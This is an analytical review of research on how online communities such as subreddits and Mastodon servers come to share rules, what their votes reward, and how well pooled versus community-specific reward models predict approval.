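Reddit's content policy overlaps with subreddits' rules, for example on harassment and spam. Fiesler and colleagues found that only 164 of 100,000 subreddits mentioned the content policy or terms of service in their descriptions, while 3,674 mentioned the user-written Reddiquette. The low count for the policy and terms is weak evidence that they did not shape subreddits' rules, since moderators can follow a policy without citing it. Subreddits could also have shaped Reddiquette, if it summarised what they already did.

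Mastodon is better evidence because rules against hate speech and harassment dominate there too, although no owner requires them. Reddit's policy therefore cannot be the only reason that communities have such rules. But many of Mastodon's administrators had left Twitter because they thought it let abuse go unpunished, and they brought firm views about moderation with them. They are also subject to national laws, which probably explain much of the attention to illegal content.

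### How much founders copy

Fiesler and colleagues looked for copying on Reddit by counting identical rules. Only 3% of the rules they read appeared word for word in more than one subreddit in the sample, and about 5% did in the larger set of 100,000 subreddits. So subreddits do not usually copy one another's rules verbatim, but the test misses copies with even one word changed, and moderators who borrow a rule have good reason to adapt it.

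Kiene, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *The Relational Origins of Rules in Online Communities*, interviewed 40 leaders of subreddits, fan-run wikis on the site Fandom, and servers in the Fediverse, the wider network that includes Mastodon. They deliberately recruited from groups of communities with similar rules. Most of the leaders had looked for a template in other communities and adapted it, and few had thought up a set of rules themselves.

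Fediverse leaders copied the most. Several took their rules from mastodon.social, a very large server run by Mastodon's creator, and some copied another server's entire list and never changed it. They wanted to show other administrators that their server was responsibly run, because those administrators could block it. Leaders on Reddit and Fandom seldom gave this reason and more often used rules to set their community apart from its neighbours. The leader of one comic-book wiki, for example, banned talk of fan fiction in its forum and complained about newcomers who expected the looser rules of a rival wiki.

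Kiene and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how the platforms work. Reddit and Fandom impose basic standards on everyone, so communities there have less need to prove they are respectable and more need to explain what makes them different. If so, not having a central owner might make communities' rules more alike, contrary to what one might expect.

These interviews cast doubt on Muralidharan and colleagues' reading of the Mastodon survey, which takes the servers' similar priorities as a sign that independent communities have converged on shared norms. They removed near-identical rules within each server but not between servers, and they left out mastodon.social but kept any servers that had copied its rules. Some of the apparent convergence could therefore come from many servers copying the same list.

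They found that having ten times as many connections to other servers was associated with only 9% more rules, a much weaker relationship than the one between server size and number of rules. This may not count against pressure from other servers as an explanation, because that pressure would mainly affect which rules an administrator chose, and perhaps not how many. A server with few connections may also worry just as much about losing them.

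The AI rules in celebrity subreddits may be another case of copying, though Lloyd and colleagues did not test for it. These subreddits tend to group their AI rules with bans on photoshopped pictures, white borders and low-resolution images. More than half of the AI rules there also dealt with the format of posts, compared with 19% of AI rules overall. Celebrity forums have an obvious reason to ban fakes, but it seems less likely that so many would independently mention AI alongside white borders.

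### Shared people and shared problems

If shared members cause communities to adopt similar rules, the sharing should come first. Zhong and Frey (2020), in *Institutional Similarity Drives Cultural Similarity among Online Communities*, tested this on about 5,000 Minecraft servers. They counted two servers as culturally similar when the same players visited both, and as institutionally similar when their administrators had installed similar plugins, add-ons that can automate rules such as a ban on cheating. Over several months, each kind of similarity increased the other, but similar plugins did much more to bring about shared players than the reverse. Shared membership may therefore be partly a result of similar rules, because people look for communities run in a way they already like.

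Game plugins differ greatly from conversational norms, and ordinary players have less say over rules than moderators do. A moderator can copy rules directly from one community to another, and one subreddit leader told Kiene and colleagues that they had done this. Another, who ran two question-and-answer subreddits, deliberately made the rules strict in one and as permissive as possible in the other. Sharing a moderator makes rules easy to copy, but it can also lead two communities to take on complementary roles.

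The evidence that similar rules come from common problems is partly about community size. Larger communities on Reddit and Mastodon have more rules, and Minecraft servers with more players have more governance plugins, which fits the idea that crowds of strangers bring trouble that small groups avoid. Some leaders' accounts also support this explanation. A server for musicians in one city limited self-promotion after promoters had begun to crowd out conversation. In a community whose members swap goods by post, members pushed out leaders who had done nothing about scams, and the new leaders immediately required photographs as proof. Leaders were sometimes recalling events from years earlier, and they may remember the problem better than where they found the wording. But copying alone is unlikely to explain these rules, since each followed a particular event in the community.

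The rules about AI are similar in this respect. A new problem reached thousands of subreddits at about the same time, Reddit gave no instructions, and rules appeared mainly where people posted pictures. Communities chose different remedies. This is roughly what one would expect if communities had met the problem separately and some had copied their close neighbours.

In practice, the explanations often apply together. One Fediverse leader, a lawyer, compared writing rules to drafting a contract, where you look at other people's documents to learn what went wrong for them. A founder who does this copies the wording of a rule before the new community has had the problem it addresses. The rule is worth copying because the problem is common.

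Dated histories of rules would allow a better test, and the archived pages used for *Reddit Rules and Rulers* might supply them. If rules spread by copying, distinctive wording should appear in one community first and later in others that share its moderators or look up to it. If communities solve problems independently, similar rules should appear in different words soon after the problem does. The present evidence suggests that copying explains much of the similarity in the Fediverse. On Reddit, it is hard to tell how much of the similarity comes from copying and how much from shared problems.

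### Why the origin of a norm matters

A norm's origin affects where else we should expect to find it. If subreddits forbid something only because Reddit requires them to, we learn little more from finding the rule in a hundred thousand subreddits than from reading Reddit's policy, and little about whether a forum with another owner has the same rule.

Copied rules are somewhat better evidence of a community's norms. If a thousand servers adopt one list, the administrators of each server decided to accept it, but its contents were chosen only once. Administrators could have deleted any rule they disliked, so they presumably at least tolerate the ones they kept. But an administrator who copies a list to avoid being blocked may care very little about some of its rules. In that case, the number of servers with a rule is a poor guide to how strongly anyone holds the norm.

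When communities separately invent the same rule to deal with a common problem, that is the best reason to expect the norm in other communities, but only in those that have the problem. Rules against mass voting, for example, have no purpose on a site without votes. Strangers talk to each other on both Reddit and Mastodon, but rules against off-topic posts are common on Reddit and rare on Mastodon because only Reddit is organised by topic.

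Of the norms in these surveys, those against harassment and hate speech seem the most likely to hold more widely. Most subreddits have a rule about respect, such rules are prominent on Mastodon even though no owner requires them, and abuse can occur wherever people talk. Copying has probably inflated the agreement on Mastodon, and Reddit's policy may have inflated it on Reddit, but neither explains the agreement on both platforms. This applies only to the general prohibition, because "be respectful" can cover anything from a ban on slurs to a ban on sarcasm.

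## What communities reward

Removals and rules are evidence of what communities reject. A comment can avoid everything a community forbids and still interest nobody, so a model meant to write welcome replies also needs evidence of what people approve of. In the broadest study of this, Goyal and colleagues examined 16,000 highly upvoted comments from 80 popular subreddits, half from 2016 and half from 2022.

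### Qualities of popular comments

The team began with the 100 subreddits on which the list of macro norms was based and excluded those that Reddit had banned or that had too few suitable comments, which left 80. From each, the team drew 100 comments per year at random from the top 5% by score, along with the comment that each one answered. The team gave each pair and a description of the subreddit to the language model GPT-4o, which listed up to three qualities that might explain the votes. If the model classified the comment as deserving downvotes instead, it output "N/A".

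This produced 249 different keywords for 2016 and 393 for 2022. After merging similar ones, first by computer and then by hand, the researchers had 64 values for 2016 and 72 for 2022. They called a value macro if it turned up in at least 60 of the 80 subreddits, meso if it turned up in 20 to 60, and micro if it turned up in fewer. Some examples:

| Value | Subreddits in 2016 | Subreddits in 2022 |
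|---|---|---|
| Humour | 80 | 79 |
| Relatability | 77 | 75 |
| Concision | 80 | meso |
| Politeness, compassion and positivity | 56 | 49 |
| Nostalgia | 53 | 27 |
| Social commentary | 43 | 25 |
| Accuracy | micro | meso |
| Guidance | micro | micro |

GPT-4o labelled half of the 2016 comments and a third of the 2022 comments as humorous, and nearly half as relatable in both years. Humour appeared among the top comments of every subreddit in 2016, even r/science and r/AskHistorians. Goyal and colleagues suggest that moderators could use the macro values as "sensible defaults" in their guidelines, but a newcomer to either of those two subreddits who took humour as the default would probably have most of their jokes removed.

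Some of the gaps in the data match written rules. Both r/science and r/legaladvice restrict personal anecdotes, and "personal" was not among the values found in either. Similarly, "guidance" was not found in r/depression or r/Showerthoughts, which restrict advice. However, the sample contained no removed comments. Moderators may have deleted the anecdotes and advice, in which case the gaps are not evidence of what voters there like. Other micro values look like chance findings. "Resilience" was found in seven subreddits in 2022, including ones for college football, films and socialism, which have no obvious reason to share it.

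The researchers also compared what two communities valued in 2016 and 2022. In r/2007scape, which discusses the online game Old School RuneScape, "agreement" and "insightful" disappeared, while "expertise", "respectful", "passion" and "critical perspective" appeared. In r/TwoXChromosomes, which centres on women's perspectives, all twelve values from 2016 remained, and the only new one was "authenticity". With 100 comments a year from each subreddit, a rare quality can appear or disappear by chance, so this is only weak evidence that one community changed more than the other.

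### How far to trust the list

Two annotators checked GPT-4o's labels on 160 of the comments from 2022 and found that 77% of the qualities it labeled were present. Their agreement with each other was 0.61, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They disagreed most about "relatable", and without it their agreement rose to 0.73. This matters because relatability is one of only two values that counted as macro in both years.

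A more serious problem is that GPT-4o saw only popular comments. If half of the unpopular comments in 2016 were also jokes, humour was common on Reddit but not especially rewarded. The list therefore mixes what people usually write with what they approve of. The annotators' check can't separate the two because it tested whether a quality was present, not whether it earned votes.

The prompt probably also made communities look more alike. It included the words GPT-4o had already used, with an instruction to reuse them where possible, which favours a few broad labels. To check the results, the researchers repeated the analysis with Gemma 3, an open model from Google. Gemma produced the same macro values for 2016 but kept concision as a macro value in 2022, so the apparent decline of concision depends on the labelling model. Every label in Gemma's final lists also appears in GPT-4o's, which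 suggests that the two analyses shared a vocabulary and were not really independent.

GPT-4o answered "N/A" for 135 comments, 122 of them from 2016. Its most common reasons were offensive language (58 comments) and personal attacks (25). All 135 comments were in the top 5% of their subreddits, so communities sometimes reward what the macro norms prohibit. The count is a poor estimate of how often this happens, because moderators had already removed many such comments and the prompt told GPT-4o that each comment had been popular.

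The votes are also biased towards early comments and established authors. A comment that nobody voted on can have the same net score as one that drew hundreds of votes in each direction, so the method misses qualities that divide a community.

### Why supportive comments may get fewer votes

The result that matters most for training concerns prosociality, meaning behaviour intended to help or benefit others. Goyal and colleagues used three existing classifiers to rate comments for supportiveness, agreement and politeness, and combined the ratings into one measure of prosociality. For each subreddit and year, they took up to 2,500 high-scoring comments and as many low-scoring ones, then tested whether prosociality predicted which group a comment was in.

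In most subreddits with a statistically significant relationship between how prosocial a comment was and its score, the relationship was negative. More prosocial comments had lower odds of a high score in 76% of these subreddits in 2016 (45 of 59) and 82% in 2022 (41 of 50), which is slightly more than half of all 80 subreddits each year. The strongest exceptions in 2016 were r/aww (pictures of cute animals), r/pokemongo and r/science. With thousands of comments per subreddit, even a weak tendency can be statistically significant, so the percentages show how widespread the pattern was but not how strong.

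A reward model that learned this pattern would score the warmer of two replies lower in many communities. The pattern doesn't show that people dislike warmth, since jokes could also explain it. Of the 2016 comments that GPT-4o labeled humorous, fewer than 10% counted as highly prosocial. If jokes get most of the votes, kind comments will do worse by comparison even if everyone likes them.

Visibility is another possible explanation. Thanks and condolences are often addressed to one person, deep in a thread where few others will read them. The analysis used prosociality as its only predictor, so it did not account for when a comment was posted or where it appeared on the page.

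The measure itself is also doubtful. The classifiers came from *Conversations Gone Alright* (2021), in which Bao, Wu and colleagues asked people which of two Reddit conversations was more prosocial and compared the answers with 22 possible measures. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, the average politeness of the replies scored 0.03 and their average supportiveness 0.05. Their total votes scored 0.55, and the length of the longest exchange between two people scored 0.62. Taken at face value, votes were a far better guide to prosociality than politeness.

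This comparison is somewhat unfair to politeness, which is measured as an average. Most of the measures that did well are totals, which grow as a conversation gets longer, and the number of replies alone scored 0.60. People may have picked the longer conversation because it contained more of everything, which would favor totals over averages. Still, the classifiers clearly miss a lot. Of the comments that GPT-4o labelled as prosocial, they rated only 46% as highly prosocial. They would probably rate a polite answer that doesn't solve somebody's problem higher than a blunt one that does.

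Gilds, special awards that Reddit users could give to posts, present the same difficulty as upvotes. *Investigating how gilds were employed on reddit* (2024) found that existing measures of prosocial behaviour did not adequately capture how gilded posts differed from others.

### How much of a quality a community wants

*ValueScope* avoids some of these problems by comparing each comment with altered versions of itself. It builds on the return potential model, which Jackson proposed in 1966. For each amount of some behaviour, the model records how much approval or disapproval a person can expect from the group. Plotting approval against amount gives a curve, and its highest point, the point of maximum return, is the amount that the group likes best. Here are three invented curves for humour, written out as expected scores:

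| | Entirely serious | A little humour | Mostly humour | Nothing but jokes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science forum | +6 | +4 | −2 | −8 |
| Film forum | +2 | +6 | +5 | +1 |
| Meme forum | −3 | +1 | +6 | +9 |

All three forums approve of a little humour, but the science forum prefers none, the film forum a little, and the meme forum as much as possible. Someone who checked only whether humour was ever welcome would miss these differences and call it a shared value.

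To estimate real curves, the researchers took up to 50,000 comments from each of 13 subreddits about gender, politics, science or finance. They used a language model to rewrite each comment in five ways along a scale, such as very toxic to very supportive, while trying to keep its content. Filters then discarded a third of the rewrites. One model placed each version on the scale, and another, trained on the subreddit's votes, predicted its score. In the paper's example, "ty!" becomes "thank you". If this raises formality by 0.2 and the predicted score by 3, the researchers credit the gain to formality, because both versions express the same gratitude.

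Every subreddit preferred supportive comments to toxic ones, but the preference was stronger in r/askscience than in its parody, r/shittyaskscience. As its rules would suggest, r/askscience also liked serious comments best. In political subreddits, formal and neutral comments did about equally well, but predicted scores fell steeply as comments became more casual.

These scores are predictions for rewritten comments that nobody posted. Given two real comments, the vote models picked the higher-scoring one about 74% of the time. Judges who knew the subjects considered 91% of the original comments suitable to post but only 71% of the rewrites, so some rewrites may have lost points for sounding odd. But awkward wording alone probably doesn't explain why supportive text scored higher than toxic text in all 13 subreddits.

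This finding is compatible with the negative result for prosociality. Among the comments people write, the warmer ones may do worse because they are less funny or less visible, even though any given comment would get fewer votes if it were more hostile. Ordinary voting data mostly contains comparisons between different comments, so a developer who wanted a model to learn how communities respond to tone would do better with pairs of replies that differ in little besides tone.

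People also seem to adjust to what each community likes. *ValueScope* followed users who were active in more than one subreddit. They were more polite, supportive and formal, and less sarcastic, in r/stocks than in r/wallstreetbets, a trading forum known for profanity. They changed much less between r/wallstreetbets and r/wallstreetbetsnew, which former members had founded hoping for a less toxic forum. Because the same people behaved differently in r/stocks and r/wallstreetbets, the differences between the two forums cannot come only from the kinds of people each attracts. Koshy and colleagues found that members adopt more of a community's vocabulary where its subject is narrow and its rules are strict, so the pressure to adapt probably varies too.

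### What members and moderators say they want

Researchers have also asked people what they value. For *Making Online Communities 'Better'* (2024), Weld, Zhang and Althoff surveyed 212 people who belonged to a total of 627 subreddits, and sorted their answers into 29 values in nine categories. For *What Makes Online Communities 'Better'?* (2022), they asked 2,769 people from 2,151 subreddits to rank nine values, adapted from those categories, by importance to their community. On average, respondents ranked content quality highest, and community size and democracy (members' input into moderators' decisions) lowest.

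We learn little from communities' agreement on quality because, as with "stay on topic", the meaning depends on the community. A good contribution is a well-sourced answer in r/AskHistorians and a clever edit in r/photoshopbattles. *Community Archetypes* (Prinster, Smith and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 12 subreddits and distinguished five types of community by their purpose: answering questions, broadening perspectives, giving support, creating content, and gathering people around a shared affiliation. Members felt a sense of community mainly when the activity typical of their type of community happened often and went well.

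Communities disagreed in fairly predictable ways about more specific values. On an eight-point scale, news communities rated trustworthiness 2.62 points more important than meme communities did. Identity-based communities, such as r/teenagers, rated inclusion 1.21 points more important than picture- and video-sharing communities did.

Communities differed most on the importance of safety, which the survey defined as the absence of offensive or harassing behaviour. It was the most important value in 171 communities and the least important in 176. These counts probably exaggerate the differences. Only 404 communities had at least three responses, so many of the extremes must reflect the view of one or two people.

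Members of the same community disagreed 47% more about how safe it was than about the current state of other values. Weld and colleagues think that the members who feel least safe are probably those who have suffered abuse. If so, an average or a vote total would hide the views of the people who know most about the problem.

Moderators ranked safety and engagement as more important than other members did, and democracy as less important. Both groups wanted somewhat more democracy on average, but moderators wanted it less than half as strongly. *Positive Reinforcement Helps Breed Positive Behavior* (Lambert, Choi and Chandrasekharan, 2024), a separate survey of moderators, identified 21 attributes that they want to encourage. Goyal and colleagues report that the most common was being prosocial, and that many moderators took explicit steps to reinforce the behaviour they wanted.

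Some moderators do not regard upvotes as a sign of quality, according to *Does Positive Reinforcement Work?* (2024). Subreddit founders seem to have similar priorities to moderators. *How Founder Motivations, Goals, and Actions Influence Early Trajectories of Online Communities* (2024) surveyed 951 recent founders and found that their goals varied, but they tended to put quality and engagement first.

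Communities' stated values therefore differ from what they reward in at least two ways. Members rank quality first, but "quality" was only a micro value in the labels from popular comments. Moderators most often want prosocial behaviour, but comments that scored as more prosocial tended to get fewer votes.

This is partly due to measurement. "Accuracy" and "clarity" are forms of quality, and both had become meso values by 2022. Many stated values, such as a community's diversity or its moderators' fairness, also cannot show up in a single comment. The values that Goyal and colleagues extracted matched 11 of the 29 in the members' taxonomy and 14 of the 21 in the moderators'.

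The rest of the difference may well be real. The surveys reached people who considered themselves members, while votes also come from casual visitors. People can also want a community to have accurate answers and still upvote every good joke. A joke takes a few seconds to read, but a careful answer may take several minutes, and some readers who would say they prefer the answer probably never finish it.

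## How much of approval a pooled model can predict

Communities reward some of the same qualities and disagree about others. To see what a model can learn from their pooled votes, it helps to split approval into two parts. Let r_c(x, y) be the approval that community c gives to reply y under post x. Then

r_c(x, y) = g(x, y) + d_c(x, y)

where g is the common part, the reply's average approval across all the communities, and d_c is the local part, the amount by which community c departs from that average. The invented scores below show the split for three replies to one question:

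| | Science forum | Film forum | Meme forum | Common part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sourced answer | +6 | +3 | 0 | +3 |
| A one-line joke | −5 | +2 | +6 | +1 |
| An insult | −8 | −6 | −4 | −6 |

The joke's local part is −6 in the science forum, +1 in the film forum and +5 in the meme forum. A model that uses only the common part ranks the answer first, the joke second and the insult last. Each forum has three pairs of replies, and the model orders eight of the nine pairs correctly. Its one error is in the meme forum, where members prefer the joke to the answer. But if moderators had removed the insults before anyone collected the votes, only three pairs would remain, and the model would get two right. A pooled model's accuracy therefore depends heavily on which replies the test includes, and it can be high even when local differences are large.

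A pooled model can also know more than the common part, because the text often gives away which community a comment came from. The model's best prediction is then roughly

g(x, y) + Σ_c P(c | x, y) · d_c(x, y)

where P(c | x, y) is the probability that the text came from community c. If the text contains no clue, the local parts cancel out and only the common part is left. If the text identifies the community for certain, the sum equals that community's local part, and the pooled model can predict as well as a model trained there. This is silent conditioning: the model applies a community's norms without anyone having told it the community.

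### Pooled and local models compared

The benchmark *VASTU* contains 75,000 comments from 15 subreddits, three for each of five subjects: gaming, science, questions and answers, advice, and politics. Half of the comments scored high for their subreddit and half scored low. To compare pooled with local training, the researchers trained one model of each type on all the comments together and a separate one on each subreddit. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random high-scoring comment above a random low-scoring one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

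| Type of model | Pooled | Local (average of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| XGBoost | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| BERT | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| ModernBERT | 0.73 | 0.74 |

Logistic regression takes a weighted sum of a comment's measured features, and XGBoost combines many small decision trees. BERT and ModernBERT are small language models that take the text itself as input.

The researchers conclude that local models consistently outperform pooled ones and that what counts as a good contribution depends on the community. The averages all point that way, but most of the gaps are tiny. ModernBERT's is 0.01, while its local scores had a standard deviation of 0.04 across the 15 subreddits. The local models could still be slightly ahead in every subreddit, since some subreddits may simply be harder for any model to predict. But an average lead of 0.01 could also come from a few subreddits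 while the pooled model does better in others. Even the largest gap, for logistic regression, is doubtful, because the paper's breakdown by subject gives the local models an average of 0.67, which would halve their lead.

The pooled ModernBERT achieves about 96% of the local models' improvement over 0.5, the score expected from guessing. Either a large shared core or silent conditioning could produce this result. A pooled logistic regression has a single weight for each feature, so it can learn that supportive wording wins votes, but it can't learn that this holds in threads about debt and not in threads about video games. The other three model types can learn such combinations, and the gaps between their pooled and local versions are smaller.

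To see which features mattered in each subject, the researchers also applied SHAP, a method that divides a model's prediction among its inputs, to the XGBoost models. Supportive, polite and agreeable wording raised predictions in the advice subreddits by 0.121 on average, more than any other group of features, but lowered them by 0.056 in gaming and 0.048 in science. First-person writing raised predictions in advice and lowered them in science, while asking questions raised them in science and lowered them in advice and politics. Readable prose raised them in most subjects. These averages show direction only roughly, because they depend on how common each kind of wording is as well as on how the model treats it. But the reversals are plausible, and *PrefPalette* (2025), which presents a model that weights qualities differently in each of 45 communities, reports similar contrasts.

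The reversals are better evidence of local norms than the small gaps in AUROC. However, they occur between communities that discuss different subjects, and the subject is the easiest thing to infer from a comment's text. A pooled model can tell a comment about a mortgage from one about a boss fight and learn a different rule for each. It will have more trouble with communities that discuss the same subject but want different answers.

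Pooling hurt prediction more in *The Language of Approval*, where Goyal and colleagues predicted which posts in 100 subreddits would reach the top quarter by score. Their pooled model had an AUROC of 0.654, while the local models averaged 0.726. Local models were ahead by 0.10 to 0.23 in the ten subreddits where they gained most, such as r/nosleep, r/DnD and r/formula1. But the pooled model was ahead by 0.10 to 0.17 in another ten, many of them devoted to memes or pictures, where the text of a post carries little information.

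The ten subreddits with the largest local gains also used more distinctive language. On a numerical measure of meaning, their posts were on average about 50% further from the Reddit-wide average than posts from the ten subreddits where pooling helped most.

One possible reason for the larger gap is that these models used summary measures of the posts instead of their text, such as readability, the share of words in various psychological categories and ten broad dimensions of meaning. These measures may be too coarse to identify which of 100 communities a post came from, which would leave the pooled model closer to predicting only the part of approval that the communities share.

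Pooling also hurt performance more when Kim and colleagues predicted removals, lowering the AUROC by about 0.10. The data and models differ, but it makes sense that removals would depend more on local norms than votes do. A moderator may be enforcing a rule that exists in one subreddit, while many voters are probably just reacting to whether they enjoyed the comment.

### What general-purpose models miss

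*VASTU* also tested three general-purpose language models that had no training on the benchmark's votes: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini. Each model had to predict whether a comment would reach the top 5% in its subreddit. With a plain prompt, the models missed over 80% of the comments that communities valued. The best AUROC under any prompt was 0.62, for GPT-4o when the prompt included the comment being answered and a description of the subreddit.

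The researchers read 150 of GPT-4o's errors. The model often treated short or obvious comments as low effort and penalised casual swearing. In gaming subreddits it rejected inside jokes as irrelevant. It also made the opposite mistake in places like r/AskHistorians, where it approved comments that sounded authoritative but were wrong. It seems to have applied one general standard of quality everywhere, which was stricter about tone than the communities were.

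The 80% figure probably overstates the problem. The prompt asked about the top 5%, but half the test comments were high-scoring, so a model that answered the question as written would say "low" far too often. Some longer prompts, which asked the model to reason first or gave it a list of basic human values, cut the miss rate by nearly 30 percentage points but barely changed the AUROC. This suggests that they mostly made the models more likely to answer "high". These models are also well behind the best ones now available.

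Training on votes helped more than prompting. A version of Gemma 3 far smaller than GPT-4o reached 0.65 after training when it saw only the comment. Adding the subreddit's name and description raised this to 0.66, and adding the comment being answered raised it to 0.71. The earlier comment helped much more than the subreddit information, although it may also contain clues to the community.

Ranking comments from least to most toxic predicted approval with an AUROC of 0.45, slightly worse than guessing. The benchmark leaves out removed comments, so it lacks the worst abuse, which is much of what communities agree about. The remaining comments include swearing and blunt jokes, which a toxicity detector can mistake for hostility, so the result doesn't mean that communities like abuse.

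### Giving the model the community's name

The pooled and local models in *VASTU* differ in both the amount of training data and the information they have about the community, so comparing them can't separate the two effects. *ComPO* (Kumar, Park and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by training on the same data with and without the subreddit's name.

Their dataset, ComPRed, contains 1.37 million training pairs from 187 subreddits in five fields. Each pair consists of two direct replies to the same question, and the preferred reply has at least twice the other's score despite being posted later. The researchers trained reward models on the pairs, then counted how often each model gave the preferred reply the higher score:

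| Field | Test pairs | Without the name | With the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 4,263 | 66.1% | 66.2% |
| Finance | 6,005 | 65.7% | 66.0% |
| Politics | 6,431 | 63.4% | 64.2% |
| History | 714 | 64.1% | 65.2% |
| Gender and sexuality | 18,412 | 63.3% | 64.5% |

The gain in history is about eight pairs, which could easily be chance. The gain in gender and sexuality is about 220 pairs, which is harder to attribute to chance. The name helped least in science, where 71 subreddits mostly divide the field by topic, and the text of a question about aircraft or tarantulas already shows its topic. It helped more in gender and politics, where people with different values discuss similar questions. One would expect this pattern if the name helps only when it adds information missing from the text.

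The researchers then trained models to write replies. They used direct preference optimization, which tunes a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They trained one model with the subreddit's name before every question and another without it. GPT-4 was given the subreddit's name, the question and two replies, and predicted which reply would get more upvotes there. The researchers also gave the first model the name of a random subreddit from the same field and compared those replies with the ones it wrote under the right name.

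| Field | Right name preferred to no name | Right name preferred to random name |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 56.7% | 52.2% |
| Science | 55.6% | 55.8% |
| History | 62.3% | 56.2% |
| Politics | 59.7% | 58.8% |
| Gender and sexuality | 55.0% | 54.0% |

A wrong name should do more harm than no name, so the right name's lead should be larger in the last column, where it is compared with a random name. In four of the five fields it is smaller. Some of the lead over the nameless model therefore probably has nothing to do with knowing the community. The two models were trained separately, and one may simply have turned out better. In a sample of the replies, readers marked 18.8% of the nameless model's as gibberish or repetitive, compared with 14.2% of the other model's. The comparison with a random name avoids this problem because the same model wrote both replies. It shows that the name has a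 real effect, which is largest in politics and small in finance.

Human judges gave similar results. For eight subreddits, three people each read about 30 questions with a reply from each model and guessed which reply would get more upvotes. They chose the named model's reply 46.5% of the time and the nameless model's 37.1%, and the rest were ties. The lead was widest in r/Conservative, at 50.6% to 27.6%. The researchers could not recruit enough members of each subreddit as judges, so they matched people on traits such as sex or political views. Only 58% of the judges used the subreddit even occasionally, and the others browsed it for a few minutes first, so the results depend partly on outsiders' impressions of each community. Agreement among the judges was also fairly low, at 0.36 where 1 is perfect.

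### Thousands of communities

Samples of 15 or even 187 subreddits leave out most of Reddit. *CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) covers 6,919 communities with 12,149 test items. Each item in its main test has a community profile written by a language model, a post, and about four comments chosen to differ in popularity and emotional tone. The model being tested must pick the comment the community preferred.

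None of the 17 models did well. Accuracy ranged from 30% for a small Llama model to 40% for DeepSeek-V3, while guessing would give about 25%. GPT-4o got 39% and Grok-4 37%. The models were even worse at predicting how approval was divided among all the comments. The best match between predicted and actual rankings was 0.17, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

These results are limited evidence of how much a pooled model could learn, because the models were not trained on the benchmark's votes. The researchers also did not correct for when comments were posted, so some of the "preferred" comments may have won because they were early. But the results suggest that a written description is a poor substitute for a community's own conversations. Models did better with a summary than with only the subreddit's basic details, and best with the raw conversation history.

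Accuracy was also noticeably lower in communities with few subscribers. Lin and Wei think that models represent such communities poorly because there is less data about them. This is plausible, but votes in small communities are also less reliable. If the top comment has four upvotes and the next has three, two passers-by can reverse the order, and no model could predict that from the text. It is unclear how much of the drop comes from the models and how much from unreliable votes.

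### Why a small gap does not prove a large shared core

The pooled models in *VASTU* and *ComPO* predicted approval nearly as well as models that had local training or were given the community's name. This does not show that nearly all approval is common to all communities, and some of the reasons can be seen in the experiments themselves.

There is good evidence that models can identify a community from its text. In another of Lin and Wei's tests, models saw a post, several comments and the division of votes among them, and had to say which of several communities they came from. GPT-4o was right 84% of the time with the votes and roughly 78% of the time without them. Yet it picked the comment that a community preferred only 39% of the time. Recognising a community is evidently easier than predicting what it prefers, and a model needs feedback from that community, or from similar ones, before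 inferring the community from text can improve its predictions much.

Kumar and colleagues tested the idea more directly by training a classifier to guess the subreddit from the question alone. Its F1 score was 98% for r/genealogy and 94% for r/flying, but only 31% for r/Conservative, where human judges had found the name most useful. Across all the questions, the named model was slightly more likely to beat a baseline when the classifier was less sure of the subreddit. They estimated that a win rate of 55% would rise to about 58% if the probability the classifier assigned to the right subreddit fell from 90% to 1%. So silent conditioning probably happens, but it may not be the main reason that names add so little.

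The local models in *VASTU* also had much less training data, at most 4,000 comments each compared with 60,000 for the pooled model. Each had to learn even what all 15 communities have in common from its own small share. With equal amounts of data, the local models would probably have a larger lead. It would be fairer to train a model on the pooled comments and then continue its training on one community, because it would keep the benefit of the larger dataset.

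Noise in the votes limits how well any model can predict approval. *The anatomy of Reddit* (2018), a review of research on the site, cites a finding that Reddit users overlooked 52% of the site's most popular links the first time someone submitted them. *Cats and Captions vs. Creators and the Clock* (2017) found that average scores peaked sharply for posts submitted at nine in the morning, and warned that raw scores may be too noisy to train accurate models even after a correction for timing. If chance reversed the labels of 30% of the comments in a balanced test, the gap between a local model with a true AUROC of 0.90 and a pooled model with 0.80 would shrink from 0.10 to 0.04, because their measured AUROCs would be 0.66 and 0.62.

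Random noise shrinks both models' leads over guessing in the same proportion, so it cannot explain why the pooled ModernBERT has 96% of the local models' lead, though it can make the gap look small in absolute terms. Influences that are the same in every community can explain it. If short comments get more votes in every subreddit because people finish reading them, a pooled model will learn this, and the effect will count towards the common part even though no community has a norm in favour of short comments. Casual visitors may also make communities' votes more alike than their members' norms. *Deliberate Exposure to Opposing Views and its Association with Behavior and Rewards* (2024) cites interviews in which moderators of r/AskHistorians reported that visitors mostly upvote comments that are attractive and fit their biases, while more accurate comments get fewer votes.

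The most serious problem is that the data often lack the replies that would best distinguish communities. In *ComPO*, a member of r/Conservative asked for a trustworthy news source. The model that wasn't given the subreddit's name recommended CNN, the *New York Times* and the *Guardian*, among others. The model that was given the name suggested *Reason*, *National Review*, Bloomberg and Fox News, and all the judges preferred its answer. Few members would post the first list in r/Conservative or the second in a liberal subreddit, so votes on actual comments rarely show how badly either list would do there.

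People hold back from posting even when they agree with a view. In the survey reported in *Mapping the Spiral of Silence* (2025), participants were much more willing to upvote a comment than to post it from their main account. Moderators remove some of the unwelcome comments that do appear, and *VASTU* and ComPRed both exclude deleted or removed material. A model that writes its own replies can easily produce an answer that no member would have posted, and communities may differ most over such answers. This may be why the community's name made more difference to the replies in *ComPO* than to the accuracy of the reward models.

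Leaving out removed comments can also hide agreement. Nearly every community would reject a racist insult, so including many such insults in a test would raise a pooled model's accuracy, as the insult did in the invented example. Omitting removed comments therefore makes both the common and the local part look smaller than they are, and we cannot tell from the accuracy figures which is understated more.

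### The same replies judged by several communities

To separate the common part of approval from the local part, researchers need judgements from several communities on the same replies. Reddit provides something close to this when people submit the same picture to several subreddits. *What's in a name?* (Lakkaraju, McAuley and Leskovec, 2013) uses such resubmissions to separate the effects of the content, its title, the community and the time of posting. These resubmissions are the nearest thing to a natural experiment, but the title often changes along with the community, and later audiences may have seen the picture before. The results also concern posts, which may not work like replies in a conversation.

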